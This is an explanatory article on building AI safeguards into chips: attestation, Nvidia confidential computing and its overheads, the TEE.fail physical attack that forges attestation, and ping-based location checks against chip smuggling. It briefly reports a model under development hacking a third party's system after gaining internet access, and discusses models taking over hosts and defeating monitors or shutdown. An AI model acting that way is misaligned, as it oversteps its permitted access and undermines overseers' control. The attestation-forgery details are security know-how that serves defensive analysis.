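# Building Safety into AI Hardware

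## What it means to put a safety property in hardware

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Most work on keeping these models safe or secure happens in software, through training methods, filters, monitoring programs and access controls. A smaller line of research is about whether some safeguards could be built into the chips and the machines around them, where an attacker would find them harder to remove. Researchers usually call these designs hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) defines the term broadly, as anything that advances an AI policy goal through functions embedded in the hardware that develops and runs AI systems. This hardware includes network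 cards and switches, and some of the mechanisms need no new chip, only an update to the driver or to the firmware (the low-level software, stored on a device, that makes the device run).

Other industries have relied on such mechanisms for years. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives some examples. A security module in the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps. Google uses a hardware mechanism to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a small security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Each mechanism makes it hard to break one narrow rule or fake one narrow fact. It is an open question how useful such narrow protections would be for AI.

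The question in its present form dates to April 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, collected ways for AI developers to support their claims with evidence. They recommended, among other things, that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators. Ordinary processors already had secure enclaves, isolated areas that shield a program and its data from the rest of the machine, but nobody had demonstrated one on hardware designed for machine learning. In one experiment they cite, training a small image classifier inside a CPU enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass over the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. These losses are tolerable, but cutting-edge models need specialised hardware. The guarantee they found most promising was that a model would never leave a particular chip. In that passage they were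 mostly worried about theft and privacy, whereas later proposals would have a chip enforce rules on its own owner, which is much more demanding.

### From the program down to the circuit

Suppose a regulator wants to cap the number of operations in any training job. Who can remove the cap depends on the level of the system at which it is enforced.

The training program is the top layer of software. A limit there is a line of code, and whoever runs the program can delete it. The program calls CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computation on GPUs. Nvidia distributes much of CUDA only as closed binaries, but that does not protect it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed Nvidia's security design from the outside, and they observed CUDA running by loading modified libraries alongside it. Below CUDA, the kernel-mode driver connects the operating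 system to the card. Nvidia publishes the driver's source code, and the same team added their own instrumentation to it. The operator, who physically holds and runs the machines, can therefore rewrite a rule at any of these levels without changing the chip.

Control starts to shift from the operator to the manufacturer at the firmware level. A GPU contains several small processors besides its main circuits, and one of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), handles start-up and resource management. Its firmware comes as ordinary files with the driver. The operator can copy those files but gains little by editing them, because the chip checks Nvidia's signature before running them. Only Nvidia can therefore change a rule in the firmware. However, Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the driver manual, documents a setting that makes the driver run without this firmware. A rule in the firmware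 therefore binds the operator only if the chip won't work without that firmware.

The bottom layer is the circuits themselves. They include the boot ROM, which is code that the factory builds into the silicon, and a set of fuses into which Nvidia burns a secret key unique to each chip. Nobody, including Nvidia, can rewrite either one after the chip leaves the factory.

People may mean different things by a rule "in hardware". Some mean a fixed circuit, which no later instruction can alter. More often they mean firmware verified with a key on the chip, which is software that only the maker can replace. Others mean a device outside the chip that measures it, such as a power meter on the rack or a network switch that counts traffic. An external device needs no new chip design, and the party that wants to check the rule can build and own it, but the operator may be able to wire around it. Most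 proposals for AI chips rely on signed firmware, whatever their names suggest, so their security depends on the mechanism that checks signatures.

### Secure boot and attestation

That machinery has two basic parts, a hash function and a digital signature. The hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different number. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this calculation "measurement" in its 2022 guide to hardware-enabled security. The digital signature identifies who signed the file. The maker keeps a private key sk and publishes the matching public key pk. To sign a firmware file m, the maker computes s = Sign(sk, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(m), s), which succeeds only if the holder of sk signed exactly that file.

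Secure boot applies this check to each stage in turn as the machine starts. On the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, the boot ROM first checks the firmware of a dedicated security processor, and on some boards a separate controller made by Microchip checks it as well. The security processor then verifies the signature on a small loader, which verifies the main firmware of the GPU System Processor and starts it. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, so everyone has to trust it. Engineers call such a starting point the root of trust, and NIST recommends keeping it small because a smaller root gives attackers less to target.

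An outsider learns nothing from a successful secure boot, however. To give outsiders evidence, the chip needs attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document on attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. The verifier starts the exchange in the variant that a later IETF draft (2025) calls challenge/response. With an H100, this variant works roughly as follows.

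1. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificates, a chain of five signed documents leading from the key that signs reports up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the GPU a nonce, an unpredictable number chosen for this one exchange.
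4. The GPU returns a report with the nonce, information that identifies its driver and firmware versions, and 64 records holding hashes of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and its firmware measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. If the nonce matches, the GPU signed the report after the challenge went out, so nobody is replaying an old one.
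6. It downloads Nvidia's reference hashes for those versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
7. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing the key to an encrypted model.

Nvidia supplies the root certificate, the revocation list and the reference hashes, so the attestation report is of little use to a verifier who distrusts Nvidia. The report also covers only which code the chip loaded, not whether that code has flaws. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than the signature on it, because a device may have recorded them at start-up. They add that, in the worst case, an attacker who obtains the attestation key can forge evidence at will.

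### Three adversaries

A protection that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. Chip makers mostly design against an outsider, or against the cloud company that hosts a customer's work. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, its commercial system for shielding data during processing. The attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with the traffic between processor and GPU, and pull the card out of its slot. The model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the wiring inside, or who refuse service. The customer wants the protection to work and runs the attestation for its own benefit.

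In governance proposals, by contrast, the adversary is the chip's own operator, who may have bought the hardware legally, can keep it in a private laboratory for years and would like the rule to fail. CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms do not usually aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How much that matters depends on the operator. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) criticises governance writers for treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, and distinguishes three grades of opponent. A company avoiding licence fees will mostly look for logical flaws. A well-funded group in a permissive country can read secrets from a chip's power draw or disturb its voltage at the critical moment. A state can edit individual circuits with an ion beam, though hardly on thousands of chips. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during manufacture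 the more serious danger from states. Against them, Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detection.

The newest potential attacker on the list is the AI model itself. This threat sounded speculative until several incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier evaluations had not shown. In August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company's misconfiguration gave it internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. Unless it recruits a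 human helper, a model can attack only through software, so it resembles the attacker chip makers already design against much more closely than a hostile operator does. Existing security features therefore seem more useful against a misbehaving model than against a misbehaving owner, provided the owner switches them on.

### What a chip can measure

An accelerator multiplies matrices and moves numbers around. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method takes about 2n³ operations, whether the numbers belong to a chatbot or a weather simulation. As Ansari notes, the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links, although Nvidia built them for debugging and the firmware exposes them. Even a single total of floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of AI computation) needs interpretation, because it counts an 8-bit operation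 the same as a 64-bit one, which takes far more circuitry. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised this problem in 2020.

O'Gara and colleagues sort the possible claims by difficulty. Compute accounting, in which the chip signs its own measurements of how much computation it has done, is the most direct. Workload classification infers that a job is probably AI training from patterns such as steady peak use and regular communication, but an operator can obscure these patterns by running unnecessary extra work. Detailed workload verification would establish facts about the model or the data, for example that a particular safety test took place. The chip's counters don't record such facts, so a program has to inspect the model to establish them, and the hardware can at best certify that this program ran unaltered.

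Each component also has only partial information. In a large cluster, a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it. When developers split a model into stages across many GPUs, only some of the GPUs handle the training data.

Hardware can restrict where a model runs, how much it computes and who can copy it, but it cannot control the purpose of a computation or the model's values. The same weights and the same multiplications produce both helpful and manipulative answers, and no circuit corresponds to the difference. The people who design tests for the model still have to determine whether it is honest.

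### The case for and against

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made the best-known argument for putting safety measures in hardware in a keynote in Santa Clara in September 2025. He said that much safety work takes for granted that the hardware is secure and behaves as intended. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he added, "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." He was unwilling to assume this because "the models are really devious". He proposed kill switches in the systems that coordinate AI clusters, telemetry in the silicon (readings that a chip reports about itself) to catch anomalous patterns of computation and memory use, and secure enclaves to enforce alignment policies on the chip.

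Ho's premise, that a monitoring program cannot survive an attacker who controls the machine beneath it, is hard to dispute. NIST makes the same point about firmware, citing LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that stayed in a computer's firmware even when the operating system was reinstalled. Ho's remedies are less convincing as a set. Telemetry and switches act on things that machines can measure, so a chip can enforce an "alignment policy" only after somebody has expressed it in measurable terms, and nobody has done that for honesty. It is also unclear how much of the programme has reached OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's summary (2026) of a talk Ho gave in August 2026 on Jalapeño, the company's first custom inference chip, is about faster responses and how OpenAI's models contributed to the design.

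Another argument for using hardware is that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects made by a few firms. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

The first drawback is the time it takes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and a further four years before enough chips in use have it. The total of five and a half to eight years is a long time in AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* pointed out that specialised chips may need new security investment with every design, which becomes very expensive when generations are short and production runs are small.

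Flaws in hardware are also hard to repair. If researchers find an error in a boot ROM, or break a cryptographic method built into the circuits, the fix is a new chip. Roots of trust can fail outside the laboratory too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction of a root secret from an AMD server processor using only software. Putting the rule in signed firmware makes it repairable, but anyone who can repair the rule can also weaken it, including whoever holds the signing key and any government that compels the holder. Outsiders also struggle to judge how well the rule has been protected. Gu and colleagues had to piece together Nvidia's design from patents, a developer forum and intercepted messages, because the company has not published full specifications.

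### How much of it exists

The proposals are at very different stages, but policy papers tend to describe them all with the same confidence. In April 2026, Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, classified 20 mechanisms by function. Seven monitor how computing power is used, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits. Ansari also rates each mechanism's maturity on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, the nine-step scale engineers use to describe how close an invention is to routine use. Where the literature disagrees, Ansari uses the more conservative rating.

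| Rating | Readiness level | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Near-term | 4–6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Speculative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals come to 26 because six mechanisms appear under two ratings, depending on the version. Limits on networking, for example, are near-term as a cap on the size of a cluster and speculative as a feature of the chip. (In the detailed descriptions three more mechanisms straddle two ratings, so the boundaries are softer than the table suggests.)

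The eight deployable entries are cloud billing records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections, cloud access controls, export controls and the reporting side of compute licensing. These control or observe hardware, but hardly any of them adds a new property to a chip. On-chip metering, off-switches and the guarantee processor (a second processor that watches the AI chip) are all in the research row, and Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

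A readiness rating shows only whether a mechanism exists. Comparing proposals also requires asking which property each mechanism secures, against whom, and who holds the keys. The iPhone's security module, which has been on sale for years, ensures that only approved software runs, even if a thief or the phone's owner tries to run something else. Apple holds the keys. The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, was also real hardware, and its stated purpose was to make its users more secure. But it gave government officials a built-in back door to private data, and CNAS lists it among the designs to avoid.

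## Nvidia's confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing is the only safety-relevant design that buyers of leading AI chips can already switch on. Nvidia opened it to early users of the H100 in July 2023 and to customers generally in February 2024. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can read the data while it is decrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper on the feature, presents it as a way to close this gap by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), another name for a secure enclave.

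Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, lets a computer calculate with data it cannot decrypt, so the customer would not have to trust the hardware to keep the data secret. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it can make a computation up to 10,000 times slower, and even a simple image classifier then takes minutes to produce an answer. That is too slow for large language models, so protecting their data still depends on hardware.

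### How a virtual machine and a GPU set up a protected link

The GPU cannot provide this protection alone, because a CPU prepares its work and feeds it data. Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A control program, the hypervisor, runs them all and can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two features of recent server CPUs, prevent the hypervisor from reading the memory of confidential virtual machines. The CPU encrypts each confidential machine's memory with a separate temporary key. The customer's operating system, GPU driver and model-serving program all run inside the confidential machine.

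The set-up then goes roughly as follows, combining the white paper's account with what Gu and colleagues observed on an H100.

1. The operator sets the confidential mode in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and resets the GPU, since the setting takes effect only after a reset.
2. The GPU starts with signed firmware and fences off most of its memory as a protected region. A firewall stops the host (the physical server and the operator's software on it) from reading that region or most of the GPU's control registers.
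3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its textbook form, both sides know a prime p and a number g. The driver picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p. The host can record both messages, but it has no practical way to compute the result.
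4. A key exchange does not show who is at the other end. Software in the virtual machine therefore asks the GPU for an attestation report and checks it, in the exchange that the previous section set out.
5. If the report passes, the user or Nvidia's software marks the GPU as ready, and only then does the driver accept work. (A user can also set this mark by hand without checking anything, so the step protects only customers who take it seriously.)
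6. Data and commands now travel in encrypted form. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read. The sender encrypts each message with a key, using a counter as the initialization vector, and puts the ciphertext and an authentication tag in the buffer. The receiver decrypts with its own copy of the counter. The tag check fails if someone has altered the ciphertext. It also fails if someone replays an old message, because the receiver's counter has since advanced. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from their shared secret so that different kinds of traffic use different keys.

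The scheme needs new keys from time to time because using the same key and counter value twice weakens the encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically. Nvidia (2025) stated in release notes from the same month that key replacement did not yet work on the B200 or on groups of Hopper GPUs. The workaround for the Hopper groups was to shut down the virtual machine and restart it.

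Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the link protects data, but Gu and colleagues got quite far. They tried every register address on an H100 from the host's side, about 4.2 million reads. Without protection, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With protection, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. Nvidia has not documented what most registers do. The team also examined six routes by which data and commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the main command channel, the contents were encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping around them was in plain text. A hostile host could therefore follow which calls the driver was making, and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. On another route, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. None of these leaks exposes a model's weights. The team could not reach a conclusion about CUDA itself, which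 carries the customer's data and programs, because its code is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

### What a remote customer learns

A customer who rents the machine from another country cannot see any of this and relies on two signed documents. The CPU signs a statement containing a hash of the software the virtual machine started with, and the GPU signs its attestation report. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes a service Nvidia runs that checks the two together against reference values. If they match, the customer can release secrets into the virtual machine.

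Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU, and the customer checks the virtual machine, but the white paper's sequence has no step in which the GPU checks the machine it is serving. The customer's trust in the whole arrangement therefore depends on the CPU.

If the CPU and GPU attestation reports pass verification, the customer knows that a genuine CPU loaded a particular piece of software and that a genuine Nvidia GPU is in confidential mode with known firmware. How useful this is depends on what the customer knows about the software, since they can't work out what an unfamiliar program does from its hash. If a developer publishes the complete contents of the virtual machine, and the program inside loads only weights with a given hash, the two reports are decent evidence that a particular model is answering and that the operator has not swapped in a cheaper or less carefully tested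 one.

The customer does not learn where the machine is, who has access to the building, or what else the operator runs on other machines. The evidence also becomes less current over time. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the links between GPUs matter as much as the link to the CPU. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, a customer can put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine, but data travels between them unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance. It seems inconsistent with the white paper's statement that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

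Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. Nvidia described the feature before delivering it. The August 2025 white paper presents encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs as a supported mode, but that month's release notes allow only one GPU per virtual machine and describe the limit as temporary. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user with eight B200s reports that NVLink does not show up in confidential mode, and later confirms that it works with driver version 590.

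Vera Rubin, which Nvidia launched in January 2026, extends the protection to a full rack. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the rack forms one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. Nvidia now designs the CPUs itself. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* reports that Nvidia credits the CPUs' confidential computing feature with making rack-wide protection possible.

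| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 8 GPUs | Plain text | Fenced off, plain text inside |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Fenced off, most likely plain text inside |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Inside the protected domain | Nvidia says "protected" |

The memory column needs explanation because sources disagree about Blackwell. The B200 keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but they studied speed and state that they did not audit any security property.

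Nvidia's own documents, however, suggest that the B200 does not encrypt traffic between the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The release notes describe the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, both Blackwell products, in almost the same words, but they mention encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the package. The white paper covers protection against devices plugged into the PCIe connection or the server's DDR memory to record traffic, but it never mentions HBM. It refers once to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but in a passage about what a hypervisor can reach. This is weak evidence for HBM encryption, which Nvidia would surely advertise if the B200 had it.

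There is also a plausible reason to leave HBM unencrypted. An attacker has to open the package to tap it, and Gu and colleagues note that this carries a high risk of destroying the chip. The B200, like the H100, therefore probably blocks outsiders from reaching its memory but does not encrypt the contents, though this isn't explicit in either document. The difference hardly matters to a cloud customer, but it could matter a great deal if the attacker owns thousands of GPUs and can afford to ruin a few.

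Clusters for training large models move data directly between GPUs in different servers over the network. In the GPU generations tested so far, confidential mode blocks these direct transfers, so the data has to go through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the transfers, but the slowdown would affect the largest training runs.

### What the protection costs

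Operators would leave confidential computing off if it halved a GPU's output. The published measurements mostly show much smaller losses, though they vary more than Nvidia's headline figure of "98% of performance" suggests.

| Measured by | Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU, one socket (TDX) | Llama 2 answering prompts | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPUs, two sockets (TDX) | Llama 2 answering prompts | 12.1–23.8% |
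| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model answering prompts | 4–8% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B answering prompts | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B answering prompts | Mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, well configured | MiniMax-M2.7 answering prompts | About 3% of throughput |
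| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Steps 11–24% longer |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B answering prompts | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

The CPU figures compare a confidential virtual machine with a bare server, so they include the loss from using any virtual machine, which was 1.8% to 5.4% in the same tests. Only two of the 14 settings in Nvidia's own table reach 98%, and the average loss is just under 4%.

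Asad and Grunseid give the most useful account of where confidential computing adds time. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report the configurations that performed badly. They ran each workload twice on the same Intel server with eight B200s, once with protection and once without. The arithmetic inside the GPU took the same time in both cases, and the slowdown arose at its boundaries.

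The first boundary is between CPU and GPU. Each time the CPU hands the GPU a piece of work, the protected command channel adds about 12 microseconds. That is nothing for a single command, but generating one token (a word or part of a word) can take many of them. In one test the serving software issued about 185 commands per step, so the estimate is

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step.

Protection added a measured 2.28 ms to a step that took 4.51 ms without it. The remedy is to record a sequence of commands in advance and submit it as one. In a synthetic test, protection made a step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent each command separately and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one recording.

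The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the standard software made the GPU wait for the copy to finish, and its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% at the highest load. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss, but the common serving programs did not yet include it by default. A customer who turns on confidential mode without the patch may therefore see the full loss.

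The second boundary is NVLink, where software cannot help as much. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The overhead depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot while processing a prompt and much less while generating the answer, so with eight GPUs the overhead was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs exchange data constantly. A company that serves chatbots could easily accept an overhead of a few percent. Losing 10% or more of a large training run would be expensive, so a developer would probably want a reason to use encryption there.

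### What it does for safety, and what it leaves out

Confidential computing's clearest benefit is protecting model weights. A developer can place a model in someone else's data centre and release the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. An administrator on the host, or a hacker who has taken over the host's operating system, then sees only ciphertext. Users' prompts, which may contain medical or financial records, are protected in the same way. However, Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine itself has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well, because the sensitive code and data are already there.

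Another benefit is the support for claims about which model runs. A regulator, or a customer, could ask a company to show that its service uses the version that passed a safety test. (Claims about how a company trained a model are harder, and a later section deals with them.)

The mechanism might also help against a misbehaving model. A monitoring program could run in its own confidential virtual machine, where a model that had taken over the host could not alter it. This would partly address the concern Richard Ho of OpenAI raised about software on untrustworthy hardware. But confidential computing does not restrain the model being monitored, even if that model runs inside a protected machine, because the technology is designed to protect the software inside from outside interference.

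The hardware does not check what a workload is for. It will run a hospital's chatbot, a stolen model or a prohibited training job with equal secrecy, as long as the firmware is genuine and the settings are right. Confidential mode also makes a chip harder to supervise in one respect. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU's performance counters could reveal what a customer is doing, so confidential mode turns them off. It also limits the server's remote-management processor to basic information about the card's health. Several governance proposals depend on such readings. In principle, firmware could hide the counters from the host and still sign a total for an outside verifier. However, the attestation report contains hashes of firmware and settings, but no total of the work done.

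The operator also decides whether to turn confidential computing on. An operator who leaves it off cannot produce a valid report, so the feature is useful as evidence only to parties, such as customers, that can require one.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. It worked on current Intel and AMD servers with all security updates installed.

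The researchers first broke confidentiality by recovering secret keys from memory that the CPU was supposed to protect. On Intel machines these included the keys that sign attestation reports, so attestation failed too, and an operator could certify a protected virtual machine that did not exist.

The attack also affected Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers did not have to break into the GPU itself. A customer relies on a virtual machine to check the GPU. If the operator can fake that virtual machine, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that the customer's work is running under protection on that GPU. The researchers demonstrated that an operator could run AI workloads without protection while the customer received evidence that they were protected.

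AMD replied that it planned no mitigation, because such physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel said the finding did not change its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. Nvidia's white paper, published two months before, lists "protection against basic physical attacks" among three main goals and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but does not define the boundary between them. The attack costs less than a good laptop, so at least by price it counts as basic.

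The improvements that Nvidia and others have documented since then mostly concern the links. Blackwell supports NVLink encryption. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe connection directly in February 2026, which should eventually make the bounce buffer unnecessary. Neither improvement changes how an Intel or AMD CPU protects its own memory, and fixing that thoroughly presumably requires new CPUs. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own CPU, so the company can no longer leave that problem to its suppliers. Outside researchers will have to test whether its design is more secure.

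### The vendor's threat model and the verifier's

The reply from Intel and AMD is reasonable for the customer they have in mind. A bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers, other tenants and a curious administrator with a remote login, all of whom would attack through software. A physical attacker would have to get past the guards, open the right server and leave without anyone noticing. The cloud company could easily carry out a physical attack, but it has signed a contract, has a reputation to lose and gains little from one client's data. The bank therefore trusts the building's physical security and uses confidential computing to reduce the number of people inside whom it has to trust.

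A verifier who wants to check the operator is in a different position. If a company has to use attestation reports to prove that it is keeping to a treaty, the company under suspicion owns the building and employs the guards. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore excludes the adversary this verifier is worried about.

The low price makes this worse, because even the weakest opponent in Ansari's grading, a company avoiding licence fees, can afford a $1,000 physical attack. Having a large number of chips adds little protection, because an operator with 100,000 GPUs can use one stolen signing key to produce many false reports without tampering with every server. Intel can revoke a key once it knows about the theft, but an operator that steals a key from its own machine has no reason to tell Intel.

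A verifier could respond by accepting reports only from listed machines, at sites that inspectors visit, with cameras or seals on the racks. The verifier would then be in a position similar to the cloud customer's, with someone other than the adversary vouching for the machines' physical security. This might well work for a few dozen large data centres. But much of the assurance would come from the inspectors and the seals, and the verifier would still have to trust both Nvidia and the CPU maker.

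## Checking where exported chips are: the Chip Security Act

A verifier who distrusts an operator's reports about what a chip is doing may still want to know which country the chip is in. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export.

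The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check where their exported chips are. Of the several methods they could use, ping-based location verification depends most on the chip itself. It times a signed reply from the chip to put an upper limit on the chip's distance from a trusted server. The adversary is a smuggler or a buyer who secretly resells the chips.

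### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how large the smuggling is. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, who acknowledges that such numbers are uncertain. Indictments and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers have to assume what share of the smuggling has been detected. Feldgoise mentions half and 90% as possible hidden shares, which would make the total two or ten times the known amount. That assumption alone could therefore change the estimate by a factor of five.

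Press reports give a similarly wide range. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, totaling between tens and hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per GPU. The motive for smuggling seems clear, since CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

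The routes are better documented than the volume. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace three routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already looking into. Feldgoise adds that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it can be diverted at any of these sales.

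Nvidia has changed its account of whether its chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The argument is now about how much smuggling there is and what to do about it.

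### Timing a reply

The ping method uses the same signatures and nonces as attestation, with a clock added.

1. A trusted server at a known place, usually called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and notes the time t₀.
2. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that only this chip holds, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes the arrival time t₁ and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which identifies the individual chip.
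4. It computes the greatest distance from which the reply could have come, d ≤ v × (t₁ − t₀) / 2, where v is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel out and back.
5. It repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion on the line can only add time.
6. Someone compares the result with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

The chip never reports a location and does not need to know it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 ms gives

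d ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km.

Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows for 100 km of distance. Suppose a landmark is in Singapore, and an exporter has declared that a GPU is in a data centre there. If the GPU is actually elsewhere, it cannot reply faster than the following times.

| Where the chip really is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply by radio |
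|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Hanoi | about 2,200 km | 22 ms | 15 ms |
| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

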